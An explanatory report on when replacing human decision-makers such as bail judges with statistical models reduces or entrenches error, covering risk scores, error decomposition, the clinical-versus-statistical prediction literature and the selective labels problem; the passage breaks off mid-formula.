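# When Replacing a Human Judge with a Model Reduces Error and When It Entrenches It

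## What it means to replace a judge with a model

Courts, lenders, employers and hospitals make many decisions that depend on a prediction about one person, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, a borrower will repay, or a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. People long made these predictions unaided, but many institutions now also have a statistical model that makes them, and researchers have compared the two. In this report, a *judge* is any person who decides individual cases, including loan officers as well as magistrates. A judge who rules on release before trial is a *bail judge*. A *model* is any rule that turns recorded facts into a prediction or a decision, from a sheet of points that a clerk adds up to a large language model. *Replacement* means that the model's output becomes the decision. A model can also serve as advice, which a person may *override*.

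### One bail case, decided three ways

Police arrest a thirty-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. A bail judge must either release him on a signed promise to return to court or demand cash, and if he cannot raise the cash, he stays in jail.

The man is fictional, but dozens of American jurisdictions do give bail judges a points score, called the Public Safety Assessment, based on nine facts about a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the points. For the risk of missing court, the man gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the recent missed court date. His total of four out of a possible seven converts to a 4 on the final scale of 1 to 6. For the risk of new crime,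 which is scored separately, he gets five points out of thirteen, which also converts to a 4.

In the first version, the bail judge decides alone. The judge has the man's record and hears his lawyer explain that he missed his court date because he was in hospital. His sister offers to drive him next time. The judge also notices that the man slouches, and this is the last hearing of a long afternoon. The judge lets him go. In the second version, the same judge also has a printout with the two scores and a recommendation of cash bail, which the judge may follow or override. In the third, a county rule requires cash bail for anyone who scores 4 or more for missing court, and nobody considers that the man was in hospital.

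Only the third version replaces the judge, and the score's sponsors do not propose it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) states that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion". *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found that judges in that New Mexico county followed the recommendation, which concerns supervision after release, in 79.2 percent of cases. They were stricter in 12.0 percent and more lenient in 8.8 percent.

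The *outcome* is what happens after the decision, here whether the man comes to court. The *prediction* is an estimate of that outcome made beforehand. Severson and Ferguson examined 22,387 cases in which the defendant went free before trial. In 1,079 of them the defendant had the same pair of scores as this man, and 339 of those defendants, or 31 percent, missed court. His scores therefore correspond to a predicted chance of about 31 percent that he will miss court. The county's cut-off of 4 is a *threshold*, which turns a prediction into a decision. If the man has to post cash but would have come to court anyway, the decision is a *false positive*. If he goes free and misses court, it is a *false negative*.

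Developers train and check a model on a *label*, the value that somebody recorded, rather than on the outcome itself. In a Utah trial of the same score, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, counted a missed court date when the court issued a bench warrant for it, so a defendant whose absence the court forgave would count as having appeared. Labels also change with court procedure. In Bernalillo County, the recorded rate of missed court dates was 19.7 percent before the Covid-19 pandemic and 33.5 percent after it. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was probably a 2022 order of the state's supreme court that required extra status hearings, which gave defendants more dates to miss. The gap between label and outcome is wider for crime, because the usual label is a new arrest or conviction and many crimes never reach the police. A label that stands in for the outcome that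 matters is called a *proxy target*.

### What the judge has to go on

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) express the difference between judge and model in notation. X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The model's prediction is f(X), a function of those facts alone. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is *private information*, facts that bear on the outcome but are missing from the model's data, and ε stands for irrelevant cues, which sway the judge but carry little or no information about the outcome. The hospital stay and the sister's car probably belong to U, while the slouch and the late hour belong to ε. The functions themselves also differ, in that f treats the same X the same way every time and g may not.

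Replacing the judge with a model therefore removes both U and ε. Irrelevant cues that vary from one hearing to the next produce *noise*, which is variation in decisions on similar cases that does not track the outcome. A cue that pushes decisions the same way in every similar case produces *bias*. Whether replacement reduces error depends on whether the gain from removing ε exceeds the loss from removing U, and there is no general reason to expect the same answer for decisions about bail, loans and chest pain.

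Whether information is private to the judge depends on what the model sees as much as on what the judge sees. The Utah judges held no hearing at this stage and worked from a file that contained the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they looked up and, in half of the trial's design, the score. The officer's account is private information relative to a score with nine inputs, but it would be part of X for a language model that reads the file.

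A judge's decisions alone cannot separate U from ε, but outcomes can help. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each judge's past decisions to see how far recorded facts account for them. Whatever such a model cannot reproduce is a mixture of U and ε. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) uses outcomes as well. It groups cases that look alike to a whole class of models and tests whether, within a group, the person's predictions still correlate with the outcome. If the correlation is strong enough, the person has information that no model in the class can extract from X. If the predictions vary within the group but the outcome does not vary with them, the extra variation is noise.

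### Three questions about one score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the model predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether the judge's decisions improve when the judge sees the prediction. They cite a comparison with drug trials, in which a compound must first show basic safety, then compare well with a placebo or current practice, before a large trial tests its effect on patients.

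A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A score can sort defendants well and still do worse than a bail judge who has the same record plus the lawyer's explanation. A score can also be more accurate than the judge and still not help as advice, if the judge ignores it or overrides it in the wrong cases. Conversely, a score that is less accurate than the judge overall may improve the judge's decisions if it is right in the cases where the judge tends to go wrong and the judge can recognise those cases.

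The Public Safety Assessment shows that a score can predict missed court dates without clearly improving a judge's decisions. In Bernalillo County, defendants with a score of 1 missed court about 11 percent of the time, and those with a 6 about 45 percent. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the score did not significantly improve a bail judge's decisions, and the score alone produced more false positives than the judge. The two results are compatible, though they come from different counties and the Wisconsin data are interim.

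The answer to the third question also depends partly on the court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes formally how a judge's willingness to follow a score might change. It may rise as the judge sees scores in more cases, and fall as the judge encounters the score's mistakes or when the score marks more people as high-risk than the system can handle. If this is roughly right, the same score could help in one court and have no effect in another.

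### Accuracy, AUC and the threshold

Comparing a judge with a model by *accuracy*, the share of cases that each gets right, is badly misleading when the outcome is rare. Bernalillo County's score includes a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime, and 4.8 percent of the released defendants were later charged with such a crime. A rule that never flags anyone is useless, yet it is right 95 percent of the time. The actual flag carries some information, since 8.7 percent of flagged defendants had a new violent charge, against 4.0 percent of the rest. But if each flag counts as a prediction of violence, those figures imply an accuracy of only about 81 percent, lower than that of the useless rule.

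For this reason researchers usually report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases that a model catches against the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The violence flag gets 0.571 and the rule that never flags anyone gets 0.5, so the AUC correctly ranks the flag higher. Severson and Ferguson report 0.668 for missed court dates, which means about two in three such pairs are ranked correctly. That value is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with values between 0.64 and 0.73.

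The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that doubled every risk would keep the same AUC. It doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether the predicted outcome occurs in about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) advises against accuracy and recommends the AUC, along with a separate check of calibration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few studies of risk scores report calibration. An overall AUC can also hide differences between groups. Among Black defendants in Bernalillo County, the violence flag's AUC was 0.530, with a margin of error that includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. All these figures come from people whom a court released, so they leave out everyone it detained.

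The AUC also doesn't determine where a court should set the threshold. If Bernalillo County had demanded cash from every defendant in the sample who scored 6 for missing court, it would have demanded it from 1,128 people who in fact appeared, while 4,695 others would have gone free and missed court. With the same model and a threshold of 4, those figures would be 5,693 and 2,340. Someone has to decide how many needless demands for cash are worth making to prevent one missed court date.

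Ben-Michael and colleagues write that decision as a number, ℓ, which is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. They score any way of deciding by the share of false negatives plus ℓ times the share of false positives. If a defendant will miss court with probability p, letting him go has an expected harm of p and acting against him has an expected harm of ℓ(1 − p), so acting is better only when p is greater than ℓ/(1 + ℓ). For the man with the 31 percent risk, cash bail makes sense only to someone who thinks a needless demand for cash is less than about half as bad as a missed court date. Using accuracy is also a value choice, though people seldom present it as one. It sets ℓ to 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad and puts the threshold at 50 percent. No score group in Bernalillo County reaches that, so a county that cared only about accuracy would never demand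 cash to prevent missed court dates.

This calculation assumes that acting against someone prevents the bad outcome. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score doesn't measure whether it does. Some defendants would get into trouble only if released without cash bail, some would do so either way, and cash bail would make things worse for others. The first two kinds can have the same high score, but cash bail helps only with the first.

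A judge and a model can therefore be equally accurate but cause very different harms. In the invented figures below, 250 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, and the judge and the model each make 250 mistakes.

| Result per 1,000 defendants | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Goes free and appears | 690 | 560 |
| Goes free and misses court (false negative) | 190 | 60 |
| Held, would have appeared (false positive) | 60 | 190 |
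| Held, would have missed court | 60 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The judge's mistakes mostly harm the court and victims waiting for a trial, while the model's mostly harm people who are jailed needlessly. Moving the model's threshold would shift this balance, so a table like this one cannot show which of the two predicts better. Real disagreements between judges and models may also come partly from different thresholds. When judges and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher in Dane County, and the judges were usually harsher in Utah.

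### Entrenched error

The two kinds of mistake also differ in whether court records show them. If the man goes free and misses court, the court can issue a warrant, and the county can count warrants. If he sits in jail but would have come to court, his case looks the same in the records as that of a man whom the court was right to hold. Ben-Michael and colleagues state formally that the records of a bail judge's decisions reveal the rate of false negatives but not the rate of false positives.

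An *entrenched error* is one that persists because the decisions it produces hide it or seem to confirm it. Jailing the man hides the error. If a high score instead brings closer supervision, officers may catch violations that they would have missed in anyone else, and the new arrests then seem to confirm the score.

A common error is not necessarily an entrenched one. The Public Safety Assessment adds two points to the new-crime sum for anyone aged 22 or younger. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found practically no correlation between that factor and new crime, as had an earlier study of the same county, and they advised the courts to look into changing or dropping it. If the factor is a mistake there, it is a common one, because it applied to 2,752 of the 22,387 cases. But it is not entrenched, because those young defendants were released and the researchers could see what they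 did. If the county had held everyone under 23, the same mistake would have done more harm, and no later study of released defendants could have found it.

Judges also entrench errors. A bail judge who never releases defendants with out-of-state addresses will never learn how many of them would have returned to court. But a more lenient colleague in the same courthouse may release some of them, and those cases supply the missing outcomes. If one model with one threshold replaces both judges, the court stops getting that evidence unless it deliberately releases some people the model would detain.

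## How a model removes inconsistency and keeps shared bias

Replacing a judge with a model removes noise but also discards private information, and one formula puts both effects on the same scale. Suppose each defendant has a true chance of missing court, given every fact known to anyone in the courtroom, and the judge and the model both estimate it. For each of them, the *mean squared error* is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true chance, so one gap of 20 percentage points counts as much as four gaps of 10.

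Call the true chance T, and assume for now that the judge sees all the private information and gives it the right weight. The judge's estimate is then T + b + e. Here b is the judge's bias, which is the same in every case, and e is noise, which averages zero and has no connection with the facts of the case. The square of b + e is b² + 2be + e², and the middle term averages zero. That leaves

judge's error = bias² + noise²

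where noise is the typical size of e, or more exactly its standard deviation.

The model has no noise, but it sees only the recorded facts. At best it gives each defendant the average of T among all defendants with the same record, and it may have a bias of its own. Its error is

model's error = (model's bias)² + V

where V, the private-information variance, measures how much T differs among defendants who look the same on paper. The model wins when V is less than noise² + (judge's bias)² − (model's bias)². Chance events after the decision, such as a late bus, add the same amount to both errors and do not affect the comparison.

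Suppose the judge overestimates risk by 4 points on average, with noise of 8, and V is 30. The judge's error is 16 + 64 = 80. An imitation model, trained to predict the judge's estimates from past cases, inherits the bias of 4, so its error is 16 + 30 = 46. An outcome model is trained to predict recorded missed court dates. With perfect records it would have no bias and an error of 30. If clerks log some late arrivals as absences, making the model's estimates 5 points too high, its error is 25 + 30 = 55, still well below the judge's.

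| | Error when V is 30 | Error when V is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 80 |
| Imitation model | 46 | 86 |
| Outcome model | 55 | 95 |

When V is 70, both models have more error than the judge, although they are as consistent as before. The imitation model has the same bias as the judge, so their errors are equal when V equals the judge's noise², which is 64.

Imitation removes noise but copies bias because the model learns the judge's average estimate for defendants with the same record. If some estimates were too high because the judge was tired, and others too low because the defendant smiled, the errors cancel. But if every estimate was 4 points too high, the average is too, and the training data contain no outcomes that could reveal the mistake. Averaging also removes the effect of relevant facts missing from the record, such as a hospital stay or a helpful sister, so V appears in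 the imitation model's error too.

If a developer trains one model on several judges, the model keeps only their average bias. Suppose cases go at random to two judges, one who overestimates risk by 10 points and one who underestimates it by 2. The court's average bias is 4, and the difference between the judges accounts for 36 of the 64 in noise². A model that imitates both has an error of 46, as before. The first judge's error is 128 and the second's is 32, so the model greatly reduces error for defendants who would have faced the first judge but increases it for everyone else. A model that imitated the first judge alone would have an error of 130.

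### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists have compared the two methods for about a century. They call it clinical prediction when a person thinks the evidence over, and statistical prediction when the method is a fixed formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

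A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin is closer to a test of private information. It compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus further test scores, an eight-page personal form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. Either the extra information had little to do with grades, which would mean a small V, or the counsellors weighted it wrongly.

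In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in every one. Grove then led a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which appeared in full in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, job performance, parole violation and business failure, among other subjects. Grove counted a win only where the gap was roughly as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the people won in 8, and the other 64 were about even. The people had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made almost no difference.

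Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight exceptions and suspect a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra information. The record is strong evidence that V was usually smaller than what the formula saved in noise and bias in the tasks psychologists chose to study, but it is weaker evidence about any particular new task. Nearly half of the studies were ties, and a tie favours the formula mainly because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

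A formula can also use people's impressions. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' own judgements, including whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale correctly predicted 90 percent of full remissions and 85 percent of the cases that did not improve, while the psychiatric staff correctly predicted 52 percent and 49 percent. The psychiatrists had noticed useful things but combined them badly. Recording such impressions in a standard form reduces V.

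### A model of the judge

An imitation model can be fitted without data on outcomes. Psychologists call the method *judgmental bootstrapping*. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The regression finds the weights that best reproduce those forecasts, and the model then applies the weights to new cases without the expert.

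Goldberg (1970) reported the classic test in *Man Versus Model of Man*. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's scores on a standard personality test. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings. For 86 percent of the psychologists, the model's scores correlated better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models still did better in 72 percent of comparisons.

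The gain was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. Goldberg derives it from an equation that plays the same role as the error formula:

gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of them, and Rₑ is the best correlation with the diagnosis that any linear model of the test scores can reach. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two models, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. C measures how well the part of the ratings that the linear model misses tracks the part of the diagnosis that the best linear model misses. The first term is the accuracy the model gains by being consistent, and the second is the accuracy it loses by leaving out skill that a linear rule cannot express. For the typical psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss was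 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05.

The same figures show that the models also copied the psychologists' bias. The typical imitation model reached a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis, about two thirds of the 0.46 reached by the best linear model of the test scores. It fell short because it gave the scores the wrong weights. If each psychologist had been wrong in a different way, averaging all 29 would have removed most of this error, but the average raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. Most of the misweighting was therefore common to the group. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their decisions will weight it wrongly too.

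Averaging the psychologists' ratings predicted the diagnosis better than modelling that average did, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.33. The error formula suggests why. If judges' noise is independent, averaging the estimates of n judges divides noise² by n and keeps any private information they all have. In the bail example, the average of three judges with a bias of 4 and noise of 8 would have an error of 16 + 64/3, or about 37, compared with 46 for the imitation model. The drawback is that every judge has to study every case.

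Camerer later concluded, in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, that bootstrapping will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, which makes it useful where outcomes are missing or vague. Later work by Armstrong reports that bootstrapping models' predictions are usually close to the experts' own, and that bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions in three studies.

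Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights beat real judges, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. An imitation model may therefore owe little to the judge's expertise beyond the choice of facts and the knowledge of which way each one counts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) discusses a case in which equal weights were used to choose a bullet for the Denver police. A linear model can do well even when the true relationship is not linear. In an experiment that Goldberg recounts, people learned a deliberately complicated pattern of sizes, shapes and colours. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear model of that person's answers reached 0.89.

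### The predicted judge

Goldberg's psychologists had no information that their models lacked, so V was zero by design. A bail hearing is a harder test for imitation, because the judge also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran that test in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They trained one model on missed court dates and another, the "predicted judge", on the judges' decisions to jail or release. The predicted judge never used outcomes, so it could do better than the judges only if their departures from their own usual pattern did more harm than good.

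The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, because their outcomes were on record. They simulated jailing some of these defendants, beginning with those the predicted judge was most likely to jail, and compared the result with stricter judges' results on similar cases. The next fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. The predicted judge achieved the same cut by jailing only 4.7 points more. When it jailed the full 6.6 points more, it cut missed court dates by 13.4 percent.

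Part of that advantage might have come from pooling many judges, as with Goldberg's average. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models beat the actual judges too. They conclude that the unrecorded factors create "noise, not signal", but the result supports only the narrower claim that noise² was larger than V in the error formula. Some of what the judges saw may have been useful but made less difference than the irrelevant cues.

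The predicted judge achieved only about half the improvement of the model trained on missed court dates. The other half is a rough measure of the bias it copied from judges. This bias appears among the defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing court. The predicted judge would very probably jail some of them but treats others, whose risk is just as high, as safe to release. Because it uses only recorded facts, this difference must come from the weight judges usually give those facts, not from a judge's mood or a defendant's manner.

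Other studies have found that particular irrelevant cues affect judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite one in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In another, immigration judges were 7 percent less likely to rule for the applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside. Differences between judges look much larger. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Part of that gap may come from different thresholds, which are not noise in the formula's sense.

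Manchanda and colleagues modeled 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they collected all the small decision trees that fitted the decisions about equally well. In about 18 percent of cases, none of these trees correctly predicted the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation each time. Some forms contained errors, and some defendants had charges in other counties that were missing from the data. In other cases, the magistrate had relied on details from the hearing, such as how violent an assault had been or a defendant's explanation that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

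The Texas study shows that judges use private information, since many of the unexplained decisions had reasons behind them. But it did not check the decisions against outcomes, and a reason on a form need not make a prediction better. Its findings are therefore compatible with the New York study, which suggests that using private information did not help on balance.

After Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases their decision trees got wrong, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for each of 17 magistrates. Because of that removal, the figure overstates how well the trees fit. The trees also differed greatly between magistrates. A magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the trees gave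 different decisions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. A model trained on all 21 magistrates would average out such differences, as in the example with two judges, and keep only the habits that most of them share.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to trusting a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would override the equation. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many different rare facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

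The error formula accounts for rare facts. If one professor in a hundred has a broken leg, and the injury cuts the chance from 84 percent to zero, it adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 84², or about 70, to V. In the bail example, a V of 70 was enough to make both models' error larger than the judge's.

Grove and Meehl reply that if people were usually right when they overrode a formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, since the two are right equally often when they agree. The studies show that people are not more accurate, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Clinicians remember the formula's mistakes that they corrected and forget the ones they introduced. Grove and Meehl add that the broken leg is an unusually favourable example, because nobody can doubt the cast or its effect on walking. In most predictions about behaviour, both the special fact and its link to the outcome are uncertain.

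They also argue that a judge who loses most disagreements with a formula may still be right to overrule it in some cases. People often disagree with a formula out of mere inconsistency, not because they know a special fact. Suppose that a judge and a formula make yes-or-no predictions and disagree in 200 cases. In 20 of them the judge knows of something like a broken leg and is right 18 times. In the other 180 the judge is right 72 times. Overall the judge is right in only 90 of the disagreements and the formula in 110. But a judge who followed the formula except in those 20 cases would be right in 126.

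Grove and Meehl therefore recommend that people override a formula only in clear-cut cases, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea. If the man who missed court last year had a surgeon's letter saying he will be under anaesthetic on his next court date, that would be a clear-cut "broken leg" case. Hospital records from last year are weaker grounds for an override. They could settle whether he was in hospital when he missed court, but nobody has measured how much a good excuse for one absence lowers the chance of another.

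## Selective labels: outcomes seen only for people who were let through

A court that wanted to know how much a good excuse matters could check how often defendants with good excuses came back, but only among those a judge had released. The judge may have released them for reasons that weren't recorded in the file. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem. The labels are the recorded outcomes, and they are *selective* because past decisions determine which cases have one. Lenders and employers have the same problem with applicants they reject.

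### A hundred defendants who look the same on paper

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A bail judge releases 60 of them, 6 of whom miss court. The judge detains the other 40, 20 of whom would have missed court if released.

| | Would appear if released | Would miss court if released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Detained | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 74 | 26 | 100 |

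The court never sees how many of the 40 detained defendants would have missed their court dates. Of the 60 released defendants with the same record, 6 missed theirs, so a model trained on the released group estimates a risk of 10 percent, while the true risk for people with this record is 26 percent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference in notation. The model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome given the record and a decision to release, but a court that wants to replace the judge needs P(Y | X), the chance given the record alone.

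The mistake does harm once the model makes the decisions. Suppose the court considers a needless detention a quarter as bad as a missed court date, so it should detain defendants whose risk of missing court is above 20 percent. The model predicts a 10 percent risk and releases all 100 defendants. Of these, 26 miss court, for a total harm of 26. A model that used the true risk of 26 percent would detain all 100, 74 of them needlessly, for a harm of 18.5. The judge's decisions lead to 6 missed court dates and 20 needless detentions, for a harm of 11.

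Testing the model on new cases would not expose the error, because new cases also have outcomes only for released defendants. One common test is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened, where a missed date counts as 1, an appearance counts as 0, and a lower score is better. On the 60 released defendants, a prediction of 10 percent scores 0.090 and a prediction of 26 percent scores 0.116. On all 100, the scores would be 0.218 and 0.192, so the court's data give the wrong model the better score. A larger sample does not help. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that with more labelled cases, the measured error rate settles on the true rate for labelled cases, which generally differs from the rate for everyone.

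How wrong the model is depends on why the judge detained those 40 people. If the judge had relied on irrelevant cues such as slouching, the detained defendants would have been no riskier than the rest, and 10 percent would have been about right for everyone. Selective labels therefore mislead most where the judge's private information is most useful, which is also where replacing the judge loses the most. If a judge detains people who are safer than those released, the model will overestimate their risk. An underestimate is easy to discover, since a court that released all 100 would soon notice the 26 missed dates. An overestimate that leads to detention is an entrenched error, which retraining on later cases may not correct.

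The missing outcomes also make some models easier to check than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Repayment records showed who was right where the model was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records where the model would have lent and the officers had refused, because no loan was made.

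Whether a defendant is released can depend on more than the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that after a judge sets cash bail, the defendant may or may not post it. Outcomes are therefore also missing for people who could not raise the money.

A missing outcome can also be recorded as if it had been observed. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support, or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. A model trained with all 1,429 labeled as not recovering largely learns when doctors stopped treatment.

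### Filling the gap from similar cases

*Imputation* fills in the missing outcomes. Its simplest form assigns each detained defendant the average outcome of released defendants with the same record. For the 100 defendants above, this predicts 4 missed dates among the 40 detained, which gives 10 percent again.

Imputation does help when the problem is that released defendants have a different mix of records from defendants as a whole. Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants with a pending charge and releases 20, of whom 6 miss court. The judge also hears 100 without one and releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. The rate among all released defendants is 14 percent. Applying 30 percent to everyone with a pending charge and 10 percent to everyone else gives an estimate of 20 percent for all 200. Reweighting gives the same figure by counting each released defendant with a pending charge as 5 people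 and each of the others as 1.25. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two methods in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is accurate in large samples if either the model of outcomes or the model of release decisions is correct.

All these versions assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same record, the decision to release carries no further information about the outcome. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) observe in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that this would hold if a lottery based on the record decided who went free. It can fail when judges use "soft information" that the data leave out, such as interviews or free text, and bail hearings consist largely of such information.

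Imputation also requires some released defendants with each kind of record. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this condition, called *positivity*, often fails even when the data contain everything the judge knew. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts release nobody with a given record, there are no defendants with that record to copy outcomes from or reweight.

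Some researchers instead use a proxy outcome that is observed for everyone. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives default on other credit products and later health as examples. The analysis then depends on how closely the proxy tracks the outcome that matters, and researchers cannot fully check this from the data for people whose outcomes are missing.

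### Contraction

One judge may detain a defendant whom another would have released. In many courts, whether a case goes to a strict or lenient judge depends on chance in scheduling. This *quasi-random assignment* makes the judges' caseloads comparable, so defendants released by a lenient judge can stand in for some of those detained by a strict one.

Suppose two judges have comparable caseloads with varied records. Out of every 100 cases, the strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 6 miss court. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a procedure called *contraction*, which starts with the lenient judge's 80 released defendants. The researcher ranks them by the model's predicted risk and removes the riskiest 20, as though the model had detained them. If 9 of those 20 missed court, the remaining 60 include 5 who did, compared with the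 strict judge's 6, so the model seems to do slightly better at the same release rate. Every figure comes from recorded outcomes, because the procedure only detains people whom a judge released. The New York test of the "predicted judge" worked this way.

Contraction, however, tests the model combined with the lenient judge's detentions. The lenient judge has already detained 20 people, perhaps for good reasons that the data don't record, and the simulated policy keeps them in jail. The model alone might release some of them. Suppose the 60 people whom the model ranks safest among all 100 include 8 of those detainees and 52 people whom the lenient judge released. If 4 of the 52 missed court, the model's own total could be anywhere from 4 to 12, because no one knows how many of the 8 detainees would have missed court. The strict judge's total of 6 is within that range, so the model alone could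 do better or worse. Rambachan and colleagues point out that, in general, contraction gives a single value from the range that the data allow.

Contraction also cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. If no judge releases more than 80 percent of defendants, nobody knows what would happen at 90 percent. The method also depends on judges having comparable caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly hears shoplifting cases and the strict judge mostly hears assaults, a difference in missed court dates may have nothing to do with how well anyone predicts.

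### Extrapolating from strict judges to lenient ones

Comparing two judges can also help estimate what would happen if the people both would detain were released. Suppose the same totals came from defendants who all look alike on paper. Moving from the strict judge to the lenient one adds 20 releases and 8 missed dates. If missed dates keep rising at that rate, releasing the last 20 people would add another 8, bringing the overall rate to 22 percent. That estimate is much closer to the true rate than 10 percent is, but it is still too low. In the original example, 20 of the strict judge's 40 detainees would have missed court, so if 8 of them are among the extra 20 whom the lenient judge releases, the other 12 are among the last 20.

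The estimate is better when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then has to be extended less far to reach a release rate of 100%. Economists call the limiting case "identification at infinity". *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the quasi-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, and reports that the correction made predictions more accurate.

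Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes who goes free but is otherwise unrelated to a defendant's risk. With two judges, their formula for the risk of people with a given record reduces to

risk = (difference in missed court dates) / (difference in releases)

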